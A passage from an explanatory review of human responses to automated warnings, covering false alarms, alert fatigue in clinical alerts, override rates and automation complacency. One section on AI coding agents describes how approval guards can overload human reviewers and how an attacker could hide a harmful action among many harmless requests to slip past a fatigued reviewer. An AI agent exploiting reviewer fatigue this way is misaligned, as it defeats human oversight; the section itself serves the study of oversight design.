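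In the Dixon experiment, one of the two values was always perfect, which may have made the alarm's weakness unusually obvious. Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this in the blurred-digit experiment described earlier, in which a red cue meant that a 3 was present and a green cue meant that it was absent. For two groups of students, red cues were right 90% of the time, while green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. For two other groups, the rates for red and green were reversed. The researchers measured how far each colour shifted a student's threshold for reporting a 3, compared with trials without a cue.

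Students complied with red cues about equally, however accurate the green cues were. But they gave green cues weight only if the red cues were right 95% of the time. When red cues were right 75% of the time, green cues had no detectable effect on the threshold, even though the green cues were as accurate as in the comparison group.

That result has a possible flaw. A 3 was present in half of the trials, so a less accurate red cue had to appear more often. Students in the 75% group would have seen about 38 green cues in every 100 trials, compared with 53 in the 95% group, so they had less chance to learn that green was trustworthy. Each group also had only 15 students, too few to rule out a small effect of misses on compliance.

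The finding that false alarms weaken reliance on silence is therefore fairly consistent, while the evidence that misses weaken compliance comes mainly from Rice.

### Why false alarms might weaken trust in silence

An operator usually discovers a false alarm within moments but may learn of a miss much later or never, so false alarms could do more damage to a general impression of the tool. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry remained when Wiczorek and colleagues made misses as visible as false alarms. They showed students a cue on every trial and told them afterwards whether their answer was right.

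Another possibility is that people are more afraid of overlooking a danger than of responding needlessly, so they stop relying on silence at the first sign of any fault. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in support. Lowering the PPV from 0.90 to 0.70 reduced compliance by about 25%, while lowering the NPV only from 0.98 to 0.93 reduced reliance on silence by about the same amount. This may not show an overreaction to misses, however, because the two changes were similar in relative terms. The share of warnings that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the chance of danger during silence rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%.

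Dixon and colleagues suggest two more explanations. Frequent alarms may be distracting, and the false-alarm-prone alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect one. Students may also have checked the gauge before an alarm sounded so that they could judge it faster. The researchers doubt this because these students responded more slowly than the others. But the alarms were frequent, always came between 5 and 12 seconds into a trial, and were false nearly half the time, so checking early might have been sensible even if it took more time than it saved.

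If students were preparing in this way, they watched the gauge because they expected a dubious warning, not because they distrusted the silence. How useful this is depends on the share of warnings that are correct (the PPV). The argument for two separate responses does not account for this, because it is based on treating each moment as a separate decision.

Outside the laboratory, operators also have a good reason to trust silence less after false alarms. Operators can apply Premise 3 only if they know the NPV, and few do. If a smoke detector goes off at random, its owner may reasonably suspect that the sensor is faulty and would also miss a fire. This explanation works less well for Dixon's students, who knew in advance which way their alarm would err and saw after each trial whether they had been right.

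### Whether false alarms are worse than misses

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses, which was true in their experiment. The response rates they report imply that students whose alarm was prone to false alarms gave about 15 wrong answers in 80 trials, compared with about 9 for students whose alarm was prone to misses and about 4 for those with a perfect alarm. The students who got false alarms even overlooked slightly more of the real failures.

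But the miss-prone alarm did little harm because students could read the gauge themselves, and they caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. A radiologist who has just overlooked a tumour is much less able to compensate when the software misses it too.

The experiment also matched misses and false alarms by number, which is fair only when danger is as common as safety. With 10 dangers in 10,000 cases, as in the earlier example, one more miss means missing another tenth of the dangers, while one more false alarm raises the false alarm rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Matching by number also does not account for how much harm each error does. Spending a few extra seconds on many false sepsis alerts may be worthwhile if it means one patient is treated in time.

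At least one experiment found that a tool helped people more when it gave more false alarms than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying an aircraft while using a display of nearby traffic that alerted them to aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right about 75% of the time. For one group of 12 pilots, it gave as many false alarms as misses. For another 12, the researchers lowered the alert's threshold so that it gave four false alarms for every miss.

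Pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Their tracking error was also about 11% lower, probably because they didn't have to watch the traffic display while the alert was silent. But they showed a mild cry-wolf effect, responding about a second more slowly in some conditions. Responding later may have improved their accuracy by giving each conflict more time to develop, but Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain so large an improvement.

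This is close to what Meyer's argument predicts when a designer lowers the threshold, except that compliance fell only slightly. The PPV was still 0.70, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect could be much worse when danger is rare and the PPV falls well below 0.50. But PPV alone does not explain why the results differ, because pilots in the eye-tracking experiment responded very slowly to the alarm prone to false alarms even though its PPV was 0.75.

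The experiments show that a false alarm takes time to answer and may also delay the response to the next true warning and draw attention away from other work while the tool is silent. A designer should include this delay and distraction in C when setting a threshold. Whether the total outweighs a miss depends on how common the danger is, how much harm it does, and whether the operator could find it without the tool.

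### Answering all, none or some of the warnings

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that warnings from automated detectors often have a low positive predictive value (PPV), meaning that only a small share of them are correct. An operator who cannot check the warnings should respond to either all of them or none, depending on how much harm comes from responding to a false warning and from ignoring a true one.

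Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants answered roughly the share of alarms that was true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. A small minority answered nearly all or nearly none.

Matching produces more mistakes than always choosing the response that is more often correct. Suppose that 30 of 100 warnings are true, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that the operator cannot tell the warnings apart. Ignoring all of them gives 70 correct decisions. An operator who matches will answer 30 warnings, of which about 9 will be true, and ignore 70, of which about 49 will be false, for a total of about 58 correct decisions. The table shows the number of correct decisions per 100 warnings at other PPVs.

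| PPV | Answer all | Answer none | Answer the true share at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 82 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 58 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 58 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 82 |

If p is the PPV, answering every warning is right with probability p, and answering none is right with probability 1 − p. Matching answers a share p of the warnings and ignores the rest, so it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot be higher than the larger of the two.

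The loss is much greater when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. In the earlier example with a PPV of 1.9%, answering all 509 warnings produced a net benefit of about 441 times the burden of one false response. An operator who matched their response rate to the PPV would answer only 9 or 10 warnings, for a net benefit of about 8 times that burden, and would ignore about 98% of the real dangers that the tool had found.

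A response rate close to the PPV does not prove that someone is matching, because an operator who checked every warning perfectly would also answer exactly the share that was true. Dixon's students responded to 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, although their overall rate of about 67%, when 56% of alarms were true, looks a little like matching. They made the right decision about 81% of the time, compared with 52% if they had answered at random at the same rate. Researchers therefore need to know which warnings people answered as well as how many, especially if people could cross-check them, as in the Berlin experiments described later.

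The same caution applies to the cry-wolf effect, because an operator who responds slowly may have stopped caring or may be checking whether the warning is true. A slow response can even be correct if the PPV is too low for an unchecked warning to justify interrupting other work.

### False warnings and unnecessary ones

So far, "false alarm" has meant any warning given when there is no real danger. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) showed that this category can include warnings with opposite effects.

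Lees and Lee put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes, in four groups of 16. Every driver faced five situations that would end in a collision unless they acted, and 12 milder ones, such as a car that edged into the lane at a junction and then stopped. One group got no warnings, and another got warnings only for the five critical situations. A third group also got warnings for the 12 milder ones. Lees and Lee call these extra alarms unnecessary, because the driver can see what caused them but does not need them. The fourth group got warnings for the critical situations and 12 others that came 100 metres before or after the milder situations, so they seemed random to the driver.

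The systems with extra warnings had the same PPV. Each gave 17 warnings, of which 5 (29%) signalled an impending collision, and neither failed to warn of a collision. By Meyer's argument, both groups should therefore comply with warnings and rely on silence to the same degree.

Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary warnings but only 35% of the random ones, though the unnecessary warnings came with something to brake for. Four of the critical situations allow a fairer comparison, because both groups got a true warning. In those situations, drivers who had received unnecessary warnings braked more often than any other group. Those who had received random ones slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 with unnecessary warnings, 3.3 with only accurate ones and 2.5 with random ones.

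Lees and Lee conclude that signal detection theory does not describe warnings well enough to predict how drivers will respond. They argue that trust depends both on whether a warning was useful and on whether people can understand why it occurred.

We can also keep the theory but change what counts as a danger. If a danger is a collision that will happen unless the driver acts, both systems had a PPV of 29%. If it is something on the road ahead that deserves attention, every warning from the system with unnecessary alarms was true, and its PPV was 100%. Drivers may have been judging the warnings by that second standard. If so, their compliance did follow the PPV, but not the PPV the designers would have calculated.

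This makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher could defend it against almost any result by redefining the danger afterwards. To avoid that, researchers would have to ask operators beforehand what they take a warning to mean. The problem also arises in practice. A hospital may count a sepsis alert as false because the patient never developed sepsis, while the nurse who found the patient seriously ill with something else may think it was right.

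In the fifth critical situation, when a parked car pulled out suddenly, the groups did not differ significantly. Drivers doing a search task on a touchscreen first reacted faster with any of the three warning systems than with none, so even random false alarms did not make true warnings useless. Undistracted drivers reacted more slowly with the accurate system than with no system, perhaps because they were waiting for a warning, a sign of the complacency discussed later.

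Lees and Lee recommend that designers work harder to remove random false alarms than unnecessary warnings. The advice is sensible for a driver's first half-hour, but the drivers in their study received a warning every minute or two, while a road test of a similar system produced about one per 100 miles. Lees and Lee acknowledge that drivers may find unnecessary warnings annoying after long use, even when they understand the cause.

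## Alert fatigue

The drivers and pilots in these experiments received warnings for minutes or hours, whereas clinicians see the same kinds of warning for years. Clinicians dismiss most warnings from drug-ordering programs, and people usually attribute this to alert fatigue. The term roughly means responding less well to warnings after receiving too many, but researchers disagree about the details and have rarely measured alert fatigue.

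*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at doctors and found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one. That review (Kane-Gill and colleagues, 2017) used the number of alerts as a proxy. An alert count measures the supposed cause of fatigue but not its effect, so a doctor who carefully answers 50 alerts a day would count as more fatigued than one who receives 20 and ignores them all.

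Ray and colleagues instead propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences on how people respond. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The definition also requires data that researchers seldom collect, since only 3 of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate.

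The proposed measure, the share of warnings that receive an appropriate response, can mislead when most warnings are false. Suppose that 10 of every 100 warnings deserve action. In the first month, a clinician acts on 9 of those 10 and correctly dismisses 85 of the other 90, for a total of 94 appropriate responses. A year later, the same clinician dismisses every warning unread, and 90 responses in 100 are still appropriate. The rate has fallen by only four points, although the clinician now misses all 10 warnings that deserve action. Researchers would see the problem only if they counted responses to true and false warnings separately.

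A baseline for measuring alert fatigue can also be hard to find. A prescriber who has rejected nearly every warning for years can't become much less responsive, and a new doctor who copies colleagues' habits may never have an attentive period to compare against.

### What alert fatigue is not

Alert fatigue is supposed to come from the number of warnings, while the cry-wolf effect comes from false ones. The two are easy to confuse because the same tools tend to cause both. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) combines the two causes by defining alert fatigue as habitual overriding caused by "a high number of irrelevant alerts".

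Alert fatigue is also different from ordinary tiredness. A doctor at the end of a night shift may dismiss a warning they would have considered properly at noon, even if it is the first in a week. Rest should fix that, but it won't fix a habit of dismissing warnings.

Prescribers also dismiss warnings because the warnings are wrong. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, even a perfectly attentive doctor would have overridden many alerts. The allergy alert that prescribers overrode most often was for acetaminophen (paracetamol). In 89 of 99 such cases, the patient's record listed an allergy to a combination of acetaminophen and another drug, such as oxycodone, so acetaminophen itself may have been harmless. Other alerts warned that a patient was about to receive two blood thinners, when the doctor was switching from one to the other.

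### More warnings or worse ones

A hypothetical example helps to separate fatigue from the cry-wolf effect. Suppose a nurse gets 10 warnings a shift, of which 3 are true, and acts on nearly all of the true ones. The hospital then makes her responsible for many more patients, and she gets 100 warnings a shift, of which 30 are true. The share of warnings that are true (the PPV) is still 30%, so each warning deserves the same response as before. If she now acts on only half of the true ones, the cry-wolf effect cannot explain the drop.

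This decline fits the definition of alert fatigue because the number of warnings caused it. But she may be as attentive as ever. If each warning takes three minutes to check, 100 warnings take five hours, and she has other work to do. In the earlier rule, C (the cost of responding to a false warning) has risen because she has less time to spare. If she is rationing her attention sensibly, the hospital needs more nurses or fewer warnings, and telling her to concentrate will not help.

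Now suppose the number of warnings stays at 10 a shift but the PPV drops from 30% to 3%, so she gets a true warning about once every three shifts. If she cannot tell true warnings from false ones, and a warning is worth acting on only when it has at least a 10% chance of being right, she should stop responding. This is the cry-wolf effect, and here it is rational. It would be a failure if she could have identified the true warnings by glancing at the patient's chart but had stopped doing so. Even then, the cause would be the high proportion of false warnings, not the number of warnings.

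On a strict definition, then, only the decline in the first case is alert fatigue. A single override results from alert fatigue when the operator would have acted on the same warning, equally likely to be true, if it had been the only one that day.

Hospitals can rarely observe a change in the number of alerts separately from a change in their positive predictive value (PPV). When Brigham and Women's replaced its homemade records system with a commercial one in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and prescribers overrode some types more often. The new system also had a lower PPV because it lacked the adjustments staff had made to the old one over the years. Either change could explain the increase in overrides.

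### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation. In overload, people miss relevant warnings because they receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. In desensitisation, a warning is most effective when it is new and becomes less effective with repetition. The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative warnings or simpler work, while the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old warnings or change how they look.

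In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year.

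The researchers looked for overload by comparing clinicians with each other. The table shows the share of reminders accepted by clinicians below and above the median on each measure. A repeat is a reminder that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

| Measure | Median | Acceptance below median | Acceptance above median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 26.7% | 15.8% |
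| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26% | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients per year | 790 | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After statistical adjustment, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower rate. These are relative decreases, so a 30% drop would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Time pressure could still have an effect, because a clinician who sees few patients a year may work part-time and be just as rushed as the others.

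To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked whether acceptance of six newly introduced reminders peaked early and then fell. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

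Ancker and colleagues conclude that their findings fit overload and do not support desensitisation. The evidence for overload is suggestive, but ignoring reminders could also be partly the cause of repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue test, the test is still overdue at the next visit and the reminder may return. A simple overload theory also does not easily explain why clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Their patients may have differed in ways that the data did not capture.

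The evidence against desensitisation is even weaker. There were only six new reminders, and clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year when these were introduced. They may have become desensitised to reminders in general, in which case acceptance of a new one would not have started high and then fallen. Acceptance of the drug alerts could not fall much either, because it was below 1%. No one checked which overrides were appropriate, so the study measured falling acceptance, which is not quite the same as fatigue.

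Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite support both desensitisation and overload as explanations. Embi and Leonard (2012) found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitisation would predict. In a randomised trial of public health messages, Baseman and colleagues (2013) found that each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence for overload than a comparison of clinicians, although remembering a message is different from acting on a warning.

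### How to read an override rate

The most common evidence for alert fatigue is the share of warnings that people override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, combined studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts on average (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

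The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An override rate of 80% alone therefore doesn't show whether the tool is poor or the clinicians are careless. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed assessed what happened to patients.

The same problem appears when reviewers judge a sample of overrides using patients' records. The table gives results for five groups of warnings. The figures for drug interactions come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, and those for kidney-related warnings from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*.

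| Warnings | Overridden | Sampled overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug warnings, outpatients | 53% | 53% |
| Drug warnings, hospital inpatients | 73% (allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs) | about 60% |
| Drug warnings, six intensive care units | 89% | 82% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% |
| Kidney-related warnings, outpatients | 78% | 29% |

The intensive care units had the highest override rate and the highest share of appropriate overrides. If the sampled overrides were typical, prescribers there wrongly dismissed about 16 of every 100 warnings, compared with about 25 in the first row, where the override rate was much lower. The comparison is rough because each group of reviewers used its own criteria, and some sampled only certain warnings or prescribers. For example, the drug-interaction sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override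 rates.

Averages also hide large differences between types of warning. For the outpatients in the first row, prescribers overrode allergy warnings and recommendations about kidney function at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

Both low and high override rates can be misleading. In intensive care, prescribers overrode 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but 18 of the 21 overrides that reviewers examined were inappropriate. The same prescribers overrode 97% of kidney-related alerts, many of which concerned routine electrolytes and had little clinical importance.

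Ray and colleagues suggest that such differences are a clue to whether people are dismissing warnings indiscriminately, since that should produce similar override rates for every type. The gap between 2.3% and 97% suggests that intensive care prescribers were still distinguishing between types. The outpatient figures look more like indiscriminate dismissal, but those prescribers may have read the kidney warnings and underestimated the risk. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly might help more than issuing fewer warnings.

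A higher override rate among people who receive more warnings is not necessarily a sign of alert fatigue. In the outpatient study of kidney-related warnings, 40 prescribers who had received more than 20 of them overrode 90.5%, while the others overrode 70% on average. Those 40 averaged only about 50 such warnings each over three years, or fewer than one every three weeks. Kidney warnings alone are unlikely to have fatigued them, though the same program also gave them other kinds. They may also have overridden more because they treated more patients with stable kidney disease, or because they renewed the same prescriptions and received the same warning each time.

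Researchers disagree on what counts as an override. Some count only the buttons that prescribers click in the warning. Others also look for later changes in the patient's record, such as a lower dose an hour after the prescriber dismissed the warning. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both methods. Including later changes raised measured acceptance from 26% to 41% in one study, from 40% to 66% in another and from 18% to 47% in the third. The broader count includes real responses that clicks don't record, but also changes that prescribers would have made without the warning.

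An alert that appears to have been accepted can later be overridden. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert ordered the same prescription again. The researchers counted these cases as overrides if the new order came within 48 hours.

### What junior doctors describe

Clicks are ambiguous, so it helps to ask the people who make them. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025 for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors described several experiences as alert fatigue. Sometimes they did not notice an alert at all. Often they recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading further. One said, "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel".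 At other times they had to work hard to understand what an alert meant and what to do about it.

The doctors often did not find it tiring to dismiss alerts at a glance. They considered this efficient, although it is risky when a dangerous drug interaction looks much like a trivial one on the screen. Alerts that took effort consistently tired them, and some doctors eventually began overriding these quickly too. Response times are therefore as ambiguous as override rates, since a quick override may reflect either expertise or indifference.

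Their accounts partly agree with the New York data. The doctors complained about alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, but seldom blamed the number of alerts alone. They also described something very like desensitisation. They had read an alert properly at first, sometimes with anxiety, and later relied on a remembered impression that it did not matter. One said that making a mistake could break the habit for a while, but that complacency returned when nothing else went wrong.

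Newton and colleagues also found causes of fatigue that counting alerts would not reveal. Newcomers saw colleagues dismiss alerts and learned that this was normal. Doctors paid less attention to alerts sent to a whole team, because anyone could deal with them, but were grateful for alerts about discharge prescriptions, for which they were personally responsible. Pagers, phone calls and messages also took up their attention. The 20 doctors were volunteers, and the researchers did not compare their accounts with records of what they had clicked, so the interviews show how fatigue can arise but not how common any form of it is.

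### Which remedies work

A remedy for alert fatigue should lead people to act on more true warnings or spend less time on false ones. Most studies report acceptance or override rates, which can improve even if people respond no better than before.

The obvious remedy for alert fatigue is to remove irrelevant warnings. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The rate could fall this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital deletes 500 of those 930, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, and accept the same 70 alerts as before. Removing the alerts still benefits the pharmacists by sparing them 500 pointless interruptions.

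Removing alerts also risks losing true warnings, and hospitals can find it hard to justify switching off anything labelled as a safety measure. When nobody improves a poor alarm, staff may disable it themselves. Hussain and colleagues mention that control tower staff had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm before a 1997 plane crash because it gave so many false warnings. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* included 48 studies on alerts. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms.

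Ancker and colleagues favour removing only repeats of the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient. In their data, clinicians who overrode the first drug alert for a patient also overrode 99.9% of the repeats. Suppressing repeats makes sense for a stable fact, such as a recorded allergy to a drug that the patient has already tolerated. It is more dangerous when the patient's condition can change. With the sepsis alerts described earlier, for example, suppressing repeats after an early false alarm could block a later true one.

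Many programs rank warnings by severity and make the serious ones more prominent or harder to dismiss. But Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts and found no sign that acceptance increased with ranking, buttons for common corrections, or a required reason for overrides. There were too few comparable studies to rule out a benefit, and the reviewers excluded studies that reported results only for the most urgent alerts, where ranking might have helped most. One of the Australian doctors doubted that appearance matters for long, since people stop noticing an alert that pops up 20 times a day, whatever its colour.

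Requiring a reason for each override is meant to make prescribers think. Some of the Australian doctors thought it did, at least for important alerts, because they had to skim the text to choose an answer. Another doctor admitted to picking whatever seemed to make sense. In intensive care, prescribers had to give a reason for overriding allergy alerts and still overrode 84% of them. The most common reason they gave for overriding exact allergy matches was "Will monitor". Hussain and colleagues note that in the primary care study of drug interactions, the records contained evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where prescribers had promised it. A "hard stop", a stricter version that is very slow or difficult to override, has in some cases kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

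The most promising remedy in the review was to send warnings to someone else, usually a pharmacist, who decides which to raise with the prescriber. Among 22 studies that also counted later changes, prescribers accepted an average of 38.7% of the advice that interrupted them on screen and 61.6% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Hussain and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist's advice is more tactful than a pop-up, that doctors are used to consulting pharmacists, and that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts.

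The comparison is limited because only seven of the studies used an alternative to pop-ups, and three of those did not involve pharmacists. The studies also covered different drugs and hospitals, so the method of delivery may not explain the whole difference. If filtering is the main reason, prescribers get advice with a higher PPV because pharmacists have dealt with the false warnings. This shifts the burden to people with more relevant expertise and perhaps more time, but does not remove it. At the children's hospital, pharmacists themselves overrode 93% of alerts. Adding a second person also causes delay, which matters little for a weekly prescription but a great deal for a warning that needs a response within seconds.

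### Approval requests from AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that can edit files, run commands and publish software. Developers often add a guard that lets routine actions through and pauses risky ones until a person approves them. The guard is a warning tool for the agent's work, and approving a paused action overrides the warning. If the guard doesn't pause an action, it goes ahead without anyone looking at it.

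Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that a guard can make a system less safe by asking for approval too often. The argument treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have handled C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

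Here n is the number of requests so far. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. A guard that asks more often lets fewer dangerous actions through itself but tires the reviewer, who then misses more. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, most chosen to be hard to judge, and looked for the request rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

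| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for approval | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The model implies a simple rule for a single request. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, r the reviewer's current reliability, and D the number of dangerous actions among later requests. While reliability is falling, one more request catches a danger with probability p × r, but it lowers the chance of catching each later danger by 0.02. If all dangers are equally bad, the request is worthwhile only when:

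p × r > 0.02 × D

When reliability is 80% and 20 dangerous actions are still to come, the guard should send an action to the reviewer only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stayed reliable until there were about 100 harmless ones.

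All of these fatigue figures come from simulation. Turan says plainly that the finding that too many requests reduce safety follows from the assumption that reliability falls with each request. Nobody measured how fast it falls in real reviewers. In the model, a fresh reviewer has perfect judgment, and there are no breaks in which to recover. Fatigue also depends only on the number of requests, as in the nurse's first case, so obviously pointless requests tire the reviewer no faster than important ones.

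Three language models acted as the paper's reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict. Their classifications of the 125 actions agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The only human judgments are Turan's labels of which actions were safe, needed approval or should never run.

The rate at which real users approve requests is as ambiguous as a hospital's override rate. If 95 of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve about 95 of them, and someone who clicks without reading will approve all 100. Developers would learn more by inserting a few simulated requests that users ought to refuse and recording how many they refuse early in a session and after dozens of approvals. If developers also varied the number of requests separately from the share that were dangerous, they could tell fatigue from the cry-wolf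 effect.

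## Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. With a warning tool, this happens between warnings, when the operator looks too seldom or too briefly for dangers the tool has missed. It differs from alert fatigue, which affects how people respond to the warnings themselves. Lees and Lee's undistracted drivers, who may have waited for a warning before reacting, are a possible example of complacency.

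By this definition, operators are complacent when they check a tool less than its record justifies. Someone who rarely checks a tool that hardly ever misses anything is not complacent. Researchers have often measured how much operators check, or just the results of that checking, without working out how much checking was justified. Most of the disagreement about complacency comes from this omission.

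### Complacency and its neighbours

A radiologist may overlook a tumour in an image for which the software gave no alert. The cause is complacency if the radiologist looked less carefully because the software was there to catch mistakes, and the software's record did not justify taking less care. The same error can also have other causes.

The radiologist may have looked carefully, noticed a faint shadow and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. This is automation bias, which means following a system's wrong output (a commission error) or missing a problem because the system did not report it (an omission error). Complacency is a way of working that can go on for years without doing harm, whereas automation bias shows up in a particular wrong decision. Checking too little can cause omission errors, but an operator can also make them after looking carefully.

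*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two problems in a simulated process-control task. Participants used a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly several times and then failed without notice, giving one group wrong advice and another group none. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. However, participants could see that the advice was missing. People using a warning tool can't tell from its silence whether it has missed something, so the experiment probably understates the harm a miss can do.

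A radiologist may also have lost the skill to recognise the tumour. Asking for a careful second look can distinguish this from complacency, because it should help a complacent radiologist at once but do little for one who has lost the skill.

Finally, attention declines over time even when no automation is involved. Citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, Bainbridge (1983) reports in *Ironies of Automation* that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Psychologists used to blame this decline on boredom and low arousal. Grier and colleagues (2003) point to newer studies in which people rated such tasks as mentally demanding, which suggests that watching for rare events wears people out. If so, a break should help. Complacency, by contrast, typically appears when people have plenty of other things to do.

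### The flight simulation experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel supply while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

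For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it detected 87.5% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. On average, they detected 33% of them, compared with 82% for participants whose routine varied in reliability.

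In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Neither unreadable gauges nor fatigue from watching them for half an hour therefore explains the earlier poor results. The problem arose when participants had to divide their attention between the gauges, steering and fuel management.

Constant reliability did harm even when it was low, which is odd, because a routine that misses nearly half of all malfunctions gives nobody a good reason to stop checking the gauges. People may have settled into a habit of not checking them, and changing the routine's performance every ten minutes may have disrupted that habit. *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) cites the experiment as evidence both that people adapt well to changes in reliability and that they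 are insensitive to its level, and the results allow both readings.

### Attention and expertise

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both problems and proposes a common explanation based on attention. An operator with several tasks gives most attention to the ones that need it. If a tool handles one task well, the operator's attention moves to the others, and usually nothing bad happens. The operator takes this as evidence that it was safe to look away and looks even less. When the tool fails, the operator either isn't looking at the relevant information or looks at it without taking it in.

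The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that instructions and training did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Competition for attention could explain these findings. An experienced pilot knows more about engines than a student, but still can't look at two instruments at once. Operators who practice with a tool that works also come to see checking as a waste of time.

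Training may work better when it includes failures of the automation. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify its advice. They still did not verify it completely, and some of the 24 participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

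### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

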